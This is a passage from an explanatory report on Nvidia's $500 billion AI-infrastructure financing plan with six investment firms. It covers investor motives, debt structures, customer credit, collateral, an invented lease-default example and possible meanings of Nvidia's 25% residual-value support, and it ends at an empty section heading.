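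Gul argues that neither Nvidia nor the six firms will, for the most part, lend their own money. That is less true of Apollo than of a firm that only manages funds, because Apollo owns the insurer Athene. According to Apollo's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the firm earned $785 million from fees in the second quarter and $877 million from Athene's spread, the difference between what Athene's investments earn and what its promises to customers cost. Apollo's shareholders would therefore share in any losses on chip loans that Athene bought.

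Huang called the money "independent" in the joint interview that CNBC (2026) broadcast on 10 August. Athene's money is independent of Nvidia but not of Apollo, as in the Broadcom deal.

### What each firm brings

Apollo managed about $1.05 trillion at the end of June 2026. Its *Investor Relations* presentation for August lists $849 billion of its assets in credit and $198 billion in equity. Athene, which sells annuities and other retirement products, had $414 billion invested. Apollo can therefore arrange a loan, keep some of it for Athene and its own funds, and sell the rest, as it did for Broadcom. It had also financed Nvidia's chips before, when it led the January loan to the vehicle that leases them to xAI.

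KKR also owns an insurer, Global Atlantic, which sells life insurance and retirement products. KKR's closest tie to Nvidia is Helix Digital Infrastructure, a venture meant to cover everything from a data center's power supply to its computing equipment. Nvidia was a founding investor. Waldemar Szlezak, KKR's head of digital infrastructure, told Axios that the firm had been talking to Nvidia for over a year, although the latest version of the plan "really picked up steam" only in the last month or so.

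BlackRock already had a data center investment group, now called the AI Infrastructure Partnership, which it founded in September 2024 with Microsoft and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Nvidia became the group's technical adviser. The group wants to raise $30 billion of equity, and up to $100 billion including debt, according to the newsletter PE Insights' *Apollo, Blackstone, Brookfield, and KKR line up behind NVIDIA*. In 2025 it led the roughly $40 billion purchase of Aligned Data Centers. When CNBC asked whether BlackRock had already raised the money for the Nvidia plan, its chief executive, Larry Fink, gave no amounts but said "We have some capital now" and that it would be raising "quite a bit more".

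Blackstone manages over $1.3 trillion and calls itself the world's largest alternative asset manager, meaning it specializes in investments other than publicly traded shares and bonds. It bought the data center company QTS for about $10 billion in 2021 and has since become one of the largest private owners of data centers. It also made several loans to CoreWeave, which Nvidia had backed early on. Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, told CNBC that CoreWeave's borrowing costs had since fallen dramatically.

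Brookfield, which manages more than $1 trillion, builds and owns power plants and data centers. It has closed the first round of a fund for AI infrastructure and plans a $100 billion data center campus in Kentucky. The week before the August announcement, Brookfield and Nvidia announced a deal to supply computing to NAVER, a South Korean internet company. Bruce Flatt, Brookfield's chief executive, said that Nvidia was putting up $1 billion and Brookfield $9 billion, and that they should repeat the arrangement "all across the world". If a platform used the same split, Nvidia would supply a tenth of the money, so the capital would no longer all come from third parties.

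Goldman Sachs is the only one of the six with a dedicated banking arm, and its main contribution would be finding buyers for the debt. Its chief executive, David Solomon, stressed the bank's "extraordinary distribution network" on CNBC. In Nvidia's joint press release, he described "investment and distribution roles" for Goldman and an opportunity to create a market for credit backed by Nvidia's systems. According to Brush and colleagues, Goldman wants to be the lead bookrunner on the public bonds. A bookrunner markets a bond, collects investors' orders and helps set the price.

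Goldman's asset-management arm, which oversees more than $4 trillion, would also earn returns from the debt. This gives Goldman clients with opposing interests, because a lower interest rate on a bond saves the vehicle selling it money but reduces the return to the investors buying it. The bank also has close personal ties to Nvidia. Jung Min, co-head of its technology, media and telecom banking, has covered the company for years, and Toshiya Hari, a former Goldman analyst who covered Nvidia's shares, joined Nvidia's investor relations team in 2025.

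### Why insurers and pension funds might buy the debt

A person who buys an annuity pays an insurer now in return for income later, often for life. The insurer invests the money and keeps what is left after paying its customers and its costs. Insurers and pension funds may both owe money decades from now. Roytburg (2026), in *Nvidia found a new way to keep the AI boom funded*, explains that they look for long-term investments whose payments match what they owe. An insurer that must pay a retiree in 2046 would like a bond that pays out in 2046, because with a shorter bond it would have to guess the interest rate at which it could reinvest the money.

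High ratings matter because insurers cannot afford many losses. Regulators also make insurers hold more capital against riskier debt, which makes it less profitable to own. An investment-grade loan that pays more than an ordinary bond with the same rating is therefore attractive to them.

Apollo says it supplies such loans, and that those it arranged in the second quarter paid about 2 percentage points more than corporate bonds with similar ratings. Part of the difference compensates investors for holding loans they cannot easily sell. Two points is a lot for an insurer like Athene, whose net spread that quarter was 1.14 points. If Athene moved a tenth of its portfolio from corporate bonds to such loans, its return on the whole portfolio would rise by about 0.2 points, more than a sixth of that spread.

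Chip loans are much less suitable for matching long obligations. They currently run for three to five years, and a five-year loan repaid in equal instalments returns the average dollar after about two and a half years. The insurer then has to reinvest the money. Longer loans would avoid this, but Apollo told shareholders that it prefers loans in which regular repayments "seek to eliminate residual value risk".

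Yield and credit ratings therefore explain insurers' interest in chip debt better than its length does. The "long-dated return" Fink promised on CNBC would fit loans on buildings and power supplies better. Short loans can still match some of an insurer's obligations, because companies such as Athene also sell annuities that guarantee an interest rate for only a few years.

Roytburg reports that Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, worries about using money from investors who want safety. Venture capital funds expect many of their investments to fail and rely on a few large successes to cover the losses. A lender cannot do that, because the best outcome of a loan is full repayment with interest. At current levels, losing just over 1% of its investments would wipe out Athene's spread for a year.

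### Money from individual savers

Executives also suggested individuals could invest. Asked what the plan meant for people's retirement funds, Fink said BlackRock would arrange private and public financing and work with pension funds around the world. He also hoped to attract some of the $9 trillion in American money market funds, which hold very safe short-term debt and let investors withdraw at any time.

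That figure is a poor guide to how much the platforms could raise. American rules limit money market funds to debt due within about 13 months, so the funds could not buy a five-year chip bond. To buy one, the funds' investors would have to take their money out and accept that the bond's price might fall before they wanted to sell.

Individuals already supply a lot of money to firms like Apollo, mostly through insurance. In the second quarter, Apollo raised $3 billion through its funds for wealthy individuals, while Athene took in $12 billion from its retail products. A saver who buys an annuity could therefore help pay for Nvidia's chips without choosing to invest in AI or knowing about the loan. The insurer would still owe the promised income if the loan failed.

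Funds that invest individuals' money directly may also face withdrawal requests before the loans come due, and they cannot quickly sell private loans to pay investors. Marc Rowan, Apollo's chief executive, told analysts that several direct-lending funds had restricted withdrawals in the months before August. Apollo is trying to make private debt easier to trade by publishing daily prices and buying and selling it for clients.

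### Private loans and public bonds

Brush and colleagues cite a person familiar with the plan as saying the platforms would raise debt through private placements with institutions and through special-purpose vehicles, which would sell bonds and lease the systems to Nvidia's customers. A vehicle might raise tens of billions of dollars at a time.

Private investors can agree to provide the money in stages as equipment arrives, as they did for Broadcom. A bond usually raises all the cash at once, so a vehicle waiting for chips would pay interest on money it could not yet use. The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors* notes that even companies with access to public markets, including Meta, have turned to private placements.

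Public bonds reach many more investors and are easier to resell, but they need more standard terms and wider disclosure. Gray told CNBC that the money would come first from private investors, because a project has no income in its first few years. Once the project earned steadily, its debt would be easier to sell publicly, and much of it would "migrate" to the public market. His account fits a new data center better than a lease on chips for a finished building, where income can start soon after the chips arrive.

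Gray's sequence also makes progress toward $500 billion harder to measure. If a platform lends $20 billion privately and the vehicle later sells $20 billion of bonds to repay the loan, the platform has raised $40 billion, but customers have only $20 billion of systems. Nvidia and the six firms have not said whether they would count such a project once or twice.

Axios expects much of the money to come through securitization, which turns payments from assets such as leases into debt that many investors can buy. Szlezak told CNBC that firms could divide the risk and sell it to investors who want to participate "anywhere in that stack".

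Fink compared the opportunity to the early market for mortgage-backed securities, where he began his career in the 1970s. A pool of mortgages contains loans to thousands of households, and most of them will keep paying if a few lose their jobs. A chip vehicle may have only one customer, so its debt would be safer only in the layers where other investors take losses first. Pooling several vehicles would help if one AI lab failed, but much less if demand for AI fell everywhere.

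### Why private markets alone were too small

Lenders normally limit how much they will lend to one company or industry. Gray said investors had been telling borrowers they wanted "only so much exposure" to a particular hyperscaler or AI lab. He hoped investors would lend more once they recognized the chips as valuable collateral in their own right. Jim Zelter, Apollo's president, thought spreading the deals across more companies would also ease worries about concentration. He also thought the buildout would need every kind of market, "not just one market of equity or debt or banks".

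The private credit market totals roughly $2.5 trillion, judging by the AI loans that Aldasoro and colleagues counted in January 2026. If private lenders supplied the whole $500 billion on top of those loans, AI's share of the market would rise from almost 8% to about 23%. Lenders that limit their lending to each industry would have to stop well before that point or raise their limits.

Public investors may have similar concerns. Roytburg cites a Goldman estimate that AI-related financing already accounts for nearly a quarter of new US investment-grade debt, before repayments. Axios reported that bond investors had periodically become nervous about the size of some AI deals. Using public markets would bring in more buyers, but many of them already own a lot of debt that depends on AI.

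### How the firms would earn fees

A firm can earn a fee for arranging a loan and selling parts of it to other investors. If it also manages the money that buys the loan, it can charge those clients every year. Apollo calls the fees for arranging and selling loans capital solutions fees. They came to $277 million from more than 100 transactions in the second quarter, up from $246 million in the first, according to Apollo's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Many investors who buy these loans later hire Apollo to manage money for them, so a sale can lead to years of management fees.

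The fee rates for the Nvidia platforms are unknown, but Apollo's results give a rough range. Its capital solutions fees in the first half of 2026 were about 0.35% of the nearly $150 billion of financing it originated, and less than 1.8% of the more than $30 billion it resold. At those rates, $500 billion of financing would generate between $1.7 billion and $8.7 billion in fees for all the arrangers together. The lower end seems more likely, since very large deals usually have lower percentage fees and the firms may keep some of the debt.

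The firms earn little until customers use the money. In Broadcom's case, Apollo will record its fee as the vehicle draws down the $35 billion, mostly between the last quarter of 2026 and the third quarter of 2027. Signing a memorandum with Nvidia brings in no such fee, so the firms have a strong incentive to complete deals.

### How large $500 billion would be

If the vehicles raised the whole sum through bonds of $20 billion to $30 billion each, they would need about 17 to 25 issues, or one every six to nine weeks for three years. The platforms would therefore have to complete deals of almost record size routinely. Apollo describes Broadcom's $35 billion deal as the largest private credit financing ever, and Meta's data center financing with the investment firm Blue Owl in October 2025 was $27 billion.

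They would probably need fewer public issues than that, because equity investors would cover part of the price and private lenders would supply much of the debt. If equity covered the usual 20–30% of the price, the debt would be $350–400 billion. If half of that debt were public, 6 to 10 issues would be enough.

| Comparison | Size | How $500 billion compares |
|---|---|---|
| Assets managed by Apollo, Blackstone, Brookfield and Goldman's asset-management arm | Over $7.3 trillion | Less than 7% |
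| All private credit, January 2026 | About $2.5 trillion | About a fifth |
| Hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales expected in 2026 | Over $305 billion | Up to 1.6 times as much |
| Hyperscalers' bond sales in 2025 | Over $100 billion | Up to five times as much |

The money a firm has available to invest is a better guide than the assets in the first comparison, which make the target look easy to meet even without counting BlackRock and KKR. Clients have already invested most of those assets, often under instructions that rule out chip loans. Apollo had a record $82 billion that clients had committed but it had not yet invested. An equal share of the Nvidia target would be about $83 billion, so if Apollo relied on existing commitments, it would use up all of that money, including money meant for other purposes.

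Apollo could provide its share more easily if it had several years and could sell most of the loans. Over three years, its share would be about $28 billion a year. That is less than a tenth of the nearly $320 billion of financing it originated in the 12 months to June, but nearly half of what it currently resells in a year. Apollo has almost a thousand potential buyers, but they would have to buy much more AI debt than they do now.

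Other borrowers would be seeking the same buyers. Gul reports that the five largest hyperscalers may borrow up to a third of their $730 billion in 2026 capital spending, or about $240 billion. Bank of America analyst Tom Curcuruto estimates that Broadcom's vehicle could have $370 billion of senior debt by mid-2029 and add about $150 billion in 2027, according to Reuters' *Private credit roundup* (2026).

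If the Nvidia platforms raised their $500 billion evenly over three years, they would add about $167 billion a year. Together with Broadcom's $150 billion, that would slightly exceed the bond sales that the Bank of England expects from the hyperscalers in 2026. Investors would probably demand higher interest rates to buy so much more debt, and those rates would hurt neoclouds and AI labs the most. Gray acknowledged that "pricing could widen out" if the scale became very large.

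## Who would borrow, and what the money would buy

The legal borrower would usually be a special-purpose vehicle, which would rent the systems to the neoclouds and AI labs that most need the platforms.

### The borrower and the customer

An AI company that leases from a vehicle owes rent, but is liable for the vehicle's loan only if it has guaranteed it. Sometimes there is a third company between the vehicle and the user. In the March loan, for example, the borrower was CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, a CoreWeave subsidiary (CoreWeave, 2026). CoreWeave operates the machines, and Meta pays to use them. CoreWeave guaranteed the debt only against specified "bad acts", which in such loans usually means misconduct such as fraud.

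In May, CoreWeave again borrowed through a subsidiary, taking out a $3.1 billion loan, but this time the parent company guaranteed the whole debt (CoreWeave, 2026). Unlike the earlier loan, this one puts the rest of CoreWeave's business at risk.

Broadcom's vehicle is simpler because it leases racks directly to Anthropic. The Nvidia platforms could use either arrangement.

### The customers and their credit

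Nvidia wants the platforms to serve AI labs, AI clouds and companies in other industries that use AI. Nvidia wrote in its blog post that many of these customers need computing power but cannot yet raise money at the scale or cost required to build quickly. In a Breakingviews column cited by Reuters, Jonathan Guilford and Karen Kwok compared Huang to a car salesman with a popular model and many eager customers, fewer and fewer of whom can afford it.

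The platforms may not help the neediest customers first. Nvidia described the customers as "qualified" without saying what would qualify them, and executives indicated that the effort would focus on Nvidia's largest customers, according to Brush and colleagues.

AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have fast-growing revenue and very large commitments. *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the labs' bankers were pressing for investment-grade ratings before the labs went public. The bankers wanted BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, according to *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级* (鲍), a Chinese report on a *Financial Times* article. Investors valued the labs at close to $1 trillion, but the labs were still losing money. Standard & Poor's had cut Oracle to BBB- that summer because of its spending on data centers, even though Oracle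 had an annual operating profit of more than $20 billion.

By late autumn the labs' hopes for investment-grade ratings looked optimistic, at least for Anthropic. KBRA used selected company data to rate it BB+, one step below investment grade, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026). Blackstone, which had earlier expected an investment-grade rating, then told investors that Anthropic might get a speculative one after its share sale, according to EconoTimes' *FT: Blackstone Says Anthropic Could Get Below-Investment-Grade Rating After IPO* (2026). Blackstone finances Anthropic's chips and has no obvious reason to talk down its credit. A small start-up, AIR Platforms, rated Anthropic investment grade and OpenAI below it, according to Forbes Türkiye's *Yapay zeka destekli girişimden OpenAI ve Anthropic'e kredi notu* (2026),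 but most insurers could not rely on a rating from such a new firm.

Anthropic seems unlikely to default in the next year, based on its accounts. It held $112.4 billion of cash at the end of June. Its prospectus showed $70.7 billion of commitments due in the 12 months after September 2026, out of a total of $900.9 billion through 2045, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026). The cash would cover the first year's commitments about one and a half times, though Anthropic also has other costs. It would need future revenue or new funding to meet the remaining $830 billion. A lender with a five-year lease is therefore relying mainly on Anthropic's growth after the first year or two.

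AI clouds can spread their risk across several customers, but they carry heavy debts of their own. In the second quarter of 2026, CoreWeave lost $626 million and paid $640 million in interest, about a quarter of its $2.6 billion revenue, according to SiliconANGLE's *Did Nvidia's Jensen Huang just make the AI buildout too big to fail?* (2026). A lender to an AI cloud depends on the cloud's customers and on the cloud's ability to build and run the cluster. Nishball and colleagues compared CoreWeave's Meta-backed loan with Meta's own bonds and found that CoreWeave paid about 0.9 percentage points more, which they attributed to the risk that CoreWeave would fail to deliver.

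A cloud company can also use a stronger company's credit without renting all its capacity to that company. Meta has agreed to buy any capacity that Nebius, another neocloud, doesn't sell to others. Marc Boroditsky of Nebius told The Information that the deal "allows us to utilize Meta's credit". Customers' prepayments cover roughly 50–60% of Nebius's related capital spending, which reduces how much it needs to borrow.

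A large bank is much less likely to default than an AI lab, but it may not want the systems for long. CoreWeave (2026) closed a $2.6 billion loan on 10 August, the day of Nvidia's announcement, to serve AI, financial and technology customers. These customers' contracts average about three years, while the loan runs for about five. CoreWeave said that global enterprises typically prefer shorter contracts. Nishball and colleagues found that inference providers, AI companies that run finished models for paying users, refused to sign for more than a year.

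If CoreWeave repaid the August loan in equal instalments, it would still owe 40% when the average customer contract ended. The lenders are relying on customers to renew, or on CoreWeave to find new ones. Three of CoreWeave's 2026 loans show how much the type of customer affects its borrowing costs.

| Loan | Amount | Customers | Moody's rating | Margin over benchmark rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | $8.5 billion | Meta | A3 | 2.25 points |
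| May | $3.1 billion | Two large companies without investment-grade ratings | Ba2 | 4.50 points |
| August | $2.6 billion | A group of companies, with contracts averaging three years | Ba2 | 5.50 points |

Friedman points out in *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt* that the May loan cost more than the March one even though CoreWeave had guaranteed it, and that the customers' weaker credit therefore outweighed the extra protection. The comparison is imperfect because CoreWeave marketed the May loan to a wider group of investors, and some of the difference may reflect what those investors usually charge for speculative debt.

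### What the platforms would pay for

The platforms would mainly buy Nvidia systems. Nvidia describes the asset as including networking, systems software and the tools developers use to write AI programs, as well as the chip. A lender can take possession of the hardware after a default, but it can't control whether developers keep using it, and the hardware's usefulness depends on them.

Some deals might also pay for data centers. Roytburg describes a vehicle that raises money for both chips and data-center infrastructure, and SiliconANGLE expects vehicles to secure the site and power as well. Nvidia's announcement is broad enough to include this because it refers to "AI infrastructure" as well as computing. But neither Nvidia nor the six firms have published a list of eligible assets or a limit on how much of the money could go to buildings and power.

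Financing the building separately often makes sense because it can house several generations of chips. One example, separate from the platforms, is Nvidia's agreement for OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio. SB Energy, a developer owned by SoftBank, will build, own and operate the campus. OpenAI is expected to occupy eight gigawatts, and the first phases should open in 2028. Perera (2026) explains in *The Continuity Stack* that Nvidia is supporting the credit for the land, power and building shell.

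A platform could buy the chips for such a campus with a five-year loan while other lenders financed the buildings for 20 years. The two groups of lenders would depend on each other, because chips earn nothing without power and a specialized data center may struggle to pay its debts without chips. If one vehicle owned everything, its lenders would have more control in a default, but they would have to finance a much larger project and wait longer for their money.

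### What would secure the debt

Unnamed people told Bloomberg that the collateral would probably be some combination of the chips and the offtake agreements, according to Advisor Perspectives. They expected the terms to vary with the type of customer and who owned the data center.

CoreWeave's March loan shows what such a package might contain. According to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026), the collateral included chips and contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion, more than twice the loan. That ratio overstates the lenders' protection, because CoreWeave has to spend part of Meta's payments on power, space and staff before it can repay them.

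The lenders also have a claim on substantially all of the subsidiary's other assets and on all of its shares. The shares matter because lenders who take them get the whole company, with its contracts still in place. If they seized only the machines, they might have to negotiate new agreements with Meta and every supplier.

Perera lists less obvious protections in the loan agreement. CoreWeave's subsidiary must identify the individual racks and chips, preserve the sellers' warranties and arrange for lenders to have access to the equipment. Without the warranties, a new operator would have to pay for repairs. If the building is rented, a landlord who hasn't been paid could keep the lenders out or cut off the power.

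That is one reason the terms would depend on who owns the data center. If an independent landlord owned the site, lenders would need its written agreement to let them stay and bring in a new operator. If the failed AI company owned it, the lenders might have to negotiate with the company's other creditors. It would be simplest if the vehicle owned the site, although the lenders would then also take on the risks of owning a building.

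Lenders also ask for more spare cash when customers are weaker. The March loan requires a debt service coverage ratio of at least 1.15, while the May loan, which has lower-rated customers, requires 1.35.

### An invented transaction

The following example is invented. A vehicle buys $10 billion of Nvidia systems and leases them to an AI lab for five years. Its owners put in $2 billion, and lenders provide $8 billion at 7% interest. The vehicle repays the principal evenly, at $1.6 billion a year. The lab pays $2.6 billion a year in rent and pays separately for power, space and maintenance.

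In the first year, the vehicle pays its lenders about $2.16 billion, including about $0.56 billion in interest, and has $0.44 billion left for its owners. The interest falls as the vehicle repays the loan.

| Year | Debt at start | Interest | Principal | Left for owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8.0 billion | $0.56 billion | $1.6 billion | $0.44 billion |
| 2 | $6.4 billion | $0.45 billion | $1.6 billion | $0.55 billion |
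| 3 | $4.8 billion | $0.34 billion | $1.6 billion | $0.66 billion |
| 4 | $3.2 billion | $0.22 billion | $1.6 billion | $0.78 billion |
| 5 | $1.6 billion | $0.11 billion | $1.6 billion | $0.89 billion |

If all goes well, the owners receive about $3.3 billion over five years on their $2 billion, a return of about 17% a year even if the systems are worthless at the end. Any money the systems bring in after that is extra profit.

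The first-year coverage ratio is 1.2, which would meet the minimum in CoreWeave's Meta-backed loan but not in its May loan. If a vehicle's only customer were a lab with a speculative credit rating, lenders would probably ask for higher rent, more equity or a guarantee.

If the lab stops paying after 18 months, the vehicle will have repaid $2.4 billion of principal and will still owe $5.6 billion. The owners will have received about $0.7 billion of their $2 billion.

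The vehicle's best option is to find another customer quickly. It owes about $2 billion in principal and interest over the next 12 months, so it could accept rent up to 23% below the old rate and still pay its lenders on time. The owners would get almost nothing at first, but they would keep the systems.

If a delay left the systems idle for six months, the vehicle would miss about $1 billion of debt payments. It would also have to pay for space and maintenance, which the lab used to cover. Many vehicles would hold some cash in reserve for this, but a reserve large enough to last six months would reduce the owners' returns.

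If the best offer was $1.3 billion a year, half the original rent, the vehicle could pay its interest but not all the principal due. Lenders might agree to wait. At that rent the vehicle would need a little over five more years to repay them, and the systems would be almost seven years old by then. Repayment of what began as a five-year loan would therefore depend on how long the chips remained useful.

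The lenders could also sell the systems. To recover everything in a sale after 18 months, they would need 56% of the original price, plus enough to cover the costs of the sale. If the systems sold for $3.5 billion, the lenders would recover about 63% of what they were owed and be $2.1 billion short. At $1.5 billion, they would recover about 27% and be $4.1 billion short. In both cases the owners would get nothing from the sale.

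These are the losses before any support from Nvidia. The vehicle could also claim unpaid rent from the lab, but it would compete with the lab's other creditors.

Lenders would have to choose between a sale and a low rent. At a 7% interest rate, $1.2 billion a year for the remaining three and a half years is worth about as much as $3.5 billion upfront. A lender that expected rents to keep falling, or that had no operator it trusted, might reasonably take the cash.

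How much the lenders recover also depends on when the lab defaults. If it had defaulted after three years, the vehicle would have owed only $3.2 billion, and a sale at $3.5 billion would have repaid the lenders in full. But the systems would have been 18 months older and so less likely to fetch that price.

### Renting the systems to someone else

The plan's supporters argue that a default need not be very costly because another company can use the same systems. In the press release, Huang described Nvidia's computing as "fungible and transferable across customers and operators". People involved in the talks told Bloomberg much the same, and Bank of America's Vivek Arya agreed that the chips are unusually easy to finance because they can be moved between operators, according to Roytburg.

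Most major AI companies already have software that runs on Nvidia's chips, so a new customer would not have to rewrite everything, as it might for a custom chip. According to Rigsby's *Nvidia and Wall Street Launch a $500 Billion AI Infrastructure Financing Push*, the platforms may also require borrowers to use designs specified by Nvidia, which another operator could take over after a default. If every cluster were built differently, a new operator would need longer to learn how to run it.

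The argument works well if a single customer fails while demand is strong. In August 2026, CoreWeave's managers said several buyers were competing for each chip it brought online. In those conditions, the hypothetical vehicle could probably find a new tenant at close to the old rent, and its lenders might lose nothing. The lenders behind CoreWeave's August loan were prepared to rely on this to some extent, but the high margin they charged suggests they did not think the risk was small.

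Even then, changing customers is harder than it sounds. Investors can't count on selling a $10 billion cluster quickly without cutting the price, so it isn't "liquid" in the usual financial sense, although Brush and colleagues reported that the computing was. SiliconANGLE compares chip leasing with aircraft leasing, in which an owner can lease a standardized asset to one airline after another. However, a plane can be flown to its next user, while a cluster's next user would usually have to move its work to the cluster. That might mean transferring huge amounts of data, and American export rules might exclude some foreign customers.

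The size of the failed customer also matters. A vehicle could replace a medium-sized company without affecting the market much. OpenAI's Ohio campus alone would be about eight times the size of Broadcom's first deal for Anthropic. If OpenAI failed, the owners of many clusters would need new tenants at the same time, and few companies could take so much capacity. The failure would also weaken other companies that might have rented the capacity. Standard & Poor's estimates that OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracted future revenue, according to 鲍. The loss of one large lab could therefore have much the same effect as a general fall in demand.

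A general fall could happen in several ways. Skeptics told Bloomberg that the construction boom might produce too much computing power in a few years. Axios points out that the current deals also assume no AI lab will find a vastly more efficient way to build or run its models. If one did, its competitors might need far fewer chips for the same work.

If better efficiency makes computing cheaper, people may use so much more of it that total spending rises. SiliconANGLE therefore treats falling rental prices as a serious warning only if companies are also using less of their capacity and lenders are tightening their terms. But the invented vehicle needs about $2 billion a year from one particular set of systems, so it could still fall short if total AI spending rose but most of the money went to newer chips.

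Contracts would protect lenders from falling prices for a while. A customer that has promised to pay $2.6 billion a year owes that amount even if similar systems now rent for $1.3 billion. But it would have a strong reason to renegotiate, and its competitors would have lower costs. Some customers would fail as a result, and their lenders would have to find new tenants at the lower rents while systems with shorter contracts were also coming back to the market.

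In the invented example, this is when a $1.5 billion sale would be most likely. The lenders could still rent out the chips, but perhaps not for enough to repay the debt. Moving the chips to another operator would help only if that operator had customers willing to pay more.

Lenders have seen something similar with IBM mainframes, which companies commonly leased in the 1980s. The owners expected to lease or sell the machines again. In 1986 Congress ended a tax credit that had encouraged this leasing, just as cheaper computers based on microprocessors were spreading. The resale value of mainframes collapsed, according to SiliconANGLE. AI chips do not depend on the same tax credit, but cheaper replacements could also reduce their value, and a lender holding thousands of them could not avoid that loss by finding a different tenant.

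## What Nvidia contributes and what risk it keeps

Nvidia has offered to bear part of such losses on some projects. Its description of the offer is so brief that, depending on how one reads a few words, Nvidia could owe either nothing or more than $2 billion for a single default.

### Supplier, convener and sometimes guarantor

Nvidia's main role is to sell the systems. If the platforms work like Broadcom's vehicle, they will pay for the systems on purchase, so Nvidia will be paid years before the lenders are repaid. Nvidia's gross margin was 75% in the quarter that ended on 26 July. At that margin, Nvidia would make a gross profit of about $7.5 billion if a vehicle spent $10 billion on its products.

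Nvidia also brought the six firms together, and it knows which customers want chips but can't yet pay for them. Neither contribution costs Nvidia much or creates an obvious liability. Nvidia does not plan to lend to the platforms regularly, although it put up a tenth of the money in its NAVER deal with Brookfield.

Nvidia's remaining role, providing residual-value support, is optional. In its blog post, Nvidia wrote that "in some cases" it may provide this support "for up to 25% of an opportunity", judging each project separately. The passage about the platforms in Nvidia's quarterly report gives no percentage and refers only to "limited residual-value support for a portion of specific projects", which Nvidia may choose to provide. A lender therefore has no right to any support until Nvidia signs a contract for a particular project.

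If Nvidia supported 25% of every project, its maximum support across the full $500 billion would be $125 billion. The real figure should be well below that, because some projects would get less than 25% and others nothing. If the percentage applies only to debt, and lenders supply the usual 70–80% of the money, the maximum falls to $88–100 billion.

### What "25%" could mean

Nvidia has not published what would trigger a payment, how long the support would last or which investors would receive the money first. These terms matter in the invented example of the lab that stops paying 18 months into its lease. The vehicle paid $10 billion for the systems and still owes $5.6 billion. Its lenders are $2.1 billion short if the systems sell for $3.5 billion, and $4.1 billion short if they sell for $1.5 billion. At least four different promises would fit Nvidia's wording.

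| What Nvidia promises | Nvidia pays after a $3.5 billion sale | Lenders still lose | Nvidia pays after a $1.5 billion sale | Lenders still lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To cover losses up to 25% of the original cost | $2.1 billion | Nothing | $2.5 billion | $1.6 billion |
| To cover losses up to 25% of the debt owed | $1.4 billion | $0.7 billion | $1.4 billion | $2.7 billion |
| To bear 25% of the loss | $0.525 billion | $1.575 billion | $1.025 billion | $3.075 billion |
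| To guarantee a resale value of 25% of the original cost | Nothing | $2.1 billion | $1 billion | $3.1 billion |

A press release could accurately use "25% residual-value support" to describe either of two different guarantees. After a $3.5 billion sale, a promise to cover losses up to 25% of the cost would repay the lenders in full, but a guaranteed minimum resale value of 25% of the cost would pay them nothing.

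The usual meaning of the term suggests a guaranteed resale value. According to Augment's *Nvidia Guaranteed Up to $105B on OpenAI's Ohio Lease*, a residual value guarantee requires the guarantor to make up the difference when an asset is worth less than a figure fixed in advance. But "up to 25% of an opportunity" sounds more like a cap based on the size of the project. It could also mean that Nvidia would fully guarantee the debt on a quarter of the systems and so bear 25% of the loss.

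Nvidia added that its support is "substantially lower than other compute-financing arrangements". Broadcom's deal, for comparison, uses 85%. If Nvidia used Broadcom's formula with 25% instead, it would guarantee only that the sale brought in at least $1.4 billion, a quarter of the $5.6 billion of debt. It would then pay nothing at either price. Such a weak guarantee would do little to reduce the interest rate, so Nvidia probably has something else in mind.

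What triggers Nvidia's support matters as much as the percentage it covers. Residual value often means the value at the end of a lease, when the hypothetical vehicle has already repaid its loan. Support that applied only then would help the vehicle's owners but not its lenders.

If Nvidia guaranteed that the systems would still be worth $2.5 billion after five years, lenders could let the vehicle repay $5.5 billion of its $8 billion loan in instalments and the last $2.5 billion by selling the systems. Its first-year payments would fall from $2.16 billion to $1.66 billion. At the same rent, its debt service coverage ratio would rise from 1.2 to almost 1.6, which is more than the lenders behind CoreWeave's May loan required. The vehicle could instead charge the lab a lower rent. But Nvidia might owe up to $2.5 billion for five-year-old chips even if the lab had never missed a payment.

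If the cap depends on the original cost, the protection also covers a larger share of the debt as the vehicle repays it. A $2.5 billion promise would cover 31% of the debt at the start, 45% after 18 months and 78% after three years. But if the support expired after two years, lenders would lose it just as newer chips were reducing the value of their collateral.

The order of payment determines how the lenders share a loss. Suppose the $5.6 billion consists of $4.5 billion of senior debt and $1.1 billion of junior debt, the systems sell for $1.5 billion, and Nvidia pays $2.5 billion under the most generous promise. If the sale proceeds and Nvidia's payment all go to the senior lenders, they lose $0.5 billion and the junior lenders lose everything. If Nvidia's money repays the junior lenders first, they lose nothing and the senior lenders lose $1.6 billion. Nvidia pays the same amount in both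 cases, but investors would demand very different interest rates on each layer of debt depending on the order.

### What the support would cost Nvidia

The largest payment in the example, $2.5 billion, is a third of Nvidia's gross profit on a $10 billion sale. If one supported project in ten failed and each failure cost Nvidia the maximum, the average cost would be $250 million per project, the same as a 2.5% discount on the sale. Ben Thompson of Stratechery, quoted by Roytburg, calls the support "in a certain sense, a price cut".

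Helping customers borrow may be a better deal for Nvidia than an ordinary price cut. A lower price would also benefit hyperscalers, which can already afford the chips, while Nvidia can limit its support to customers who need help borrowing. Nvidia also pays for this support only if something goes wrong.

Nvidia could probably pay even the full $125 billion if it came due while its business was strong. At the end of July, it had $56.6 billion in cash and marketable debt securities and another $42.8 billion in publicly traded shares. Its operations had generated $74.4 billion of cash in six months, a rate that would produce $125 billion in about ten months. However, the projects it supports are most likely to fail together, probably when Nvidia's own cash flow is falling.

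Nvidia also influences the value of the chips it would be guaranteeing. Its software updates can make installed chips more useful, but each new generation makes the old ones less competitive. Nvidia began production shipments of its latest generation, Vera Rubin, in the same quarter it announced the platforms. Large guarantees on older chips would give Nvidia some reason to slow its new products or raise their price. Competition from Broadcom and others makes that difficult, so Nvidia would more likely accept some losses on old chips to sell new ones.

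### The guarantee for OpenAI in Ohio

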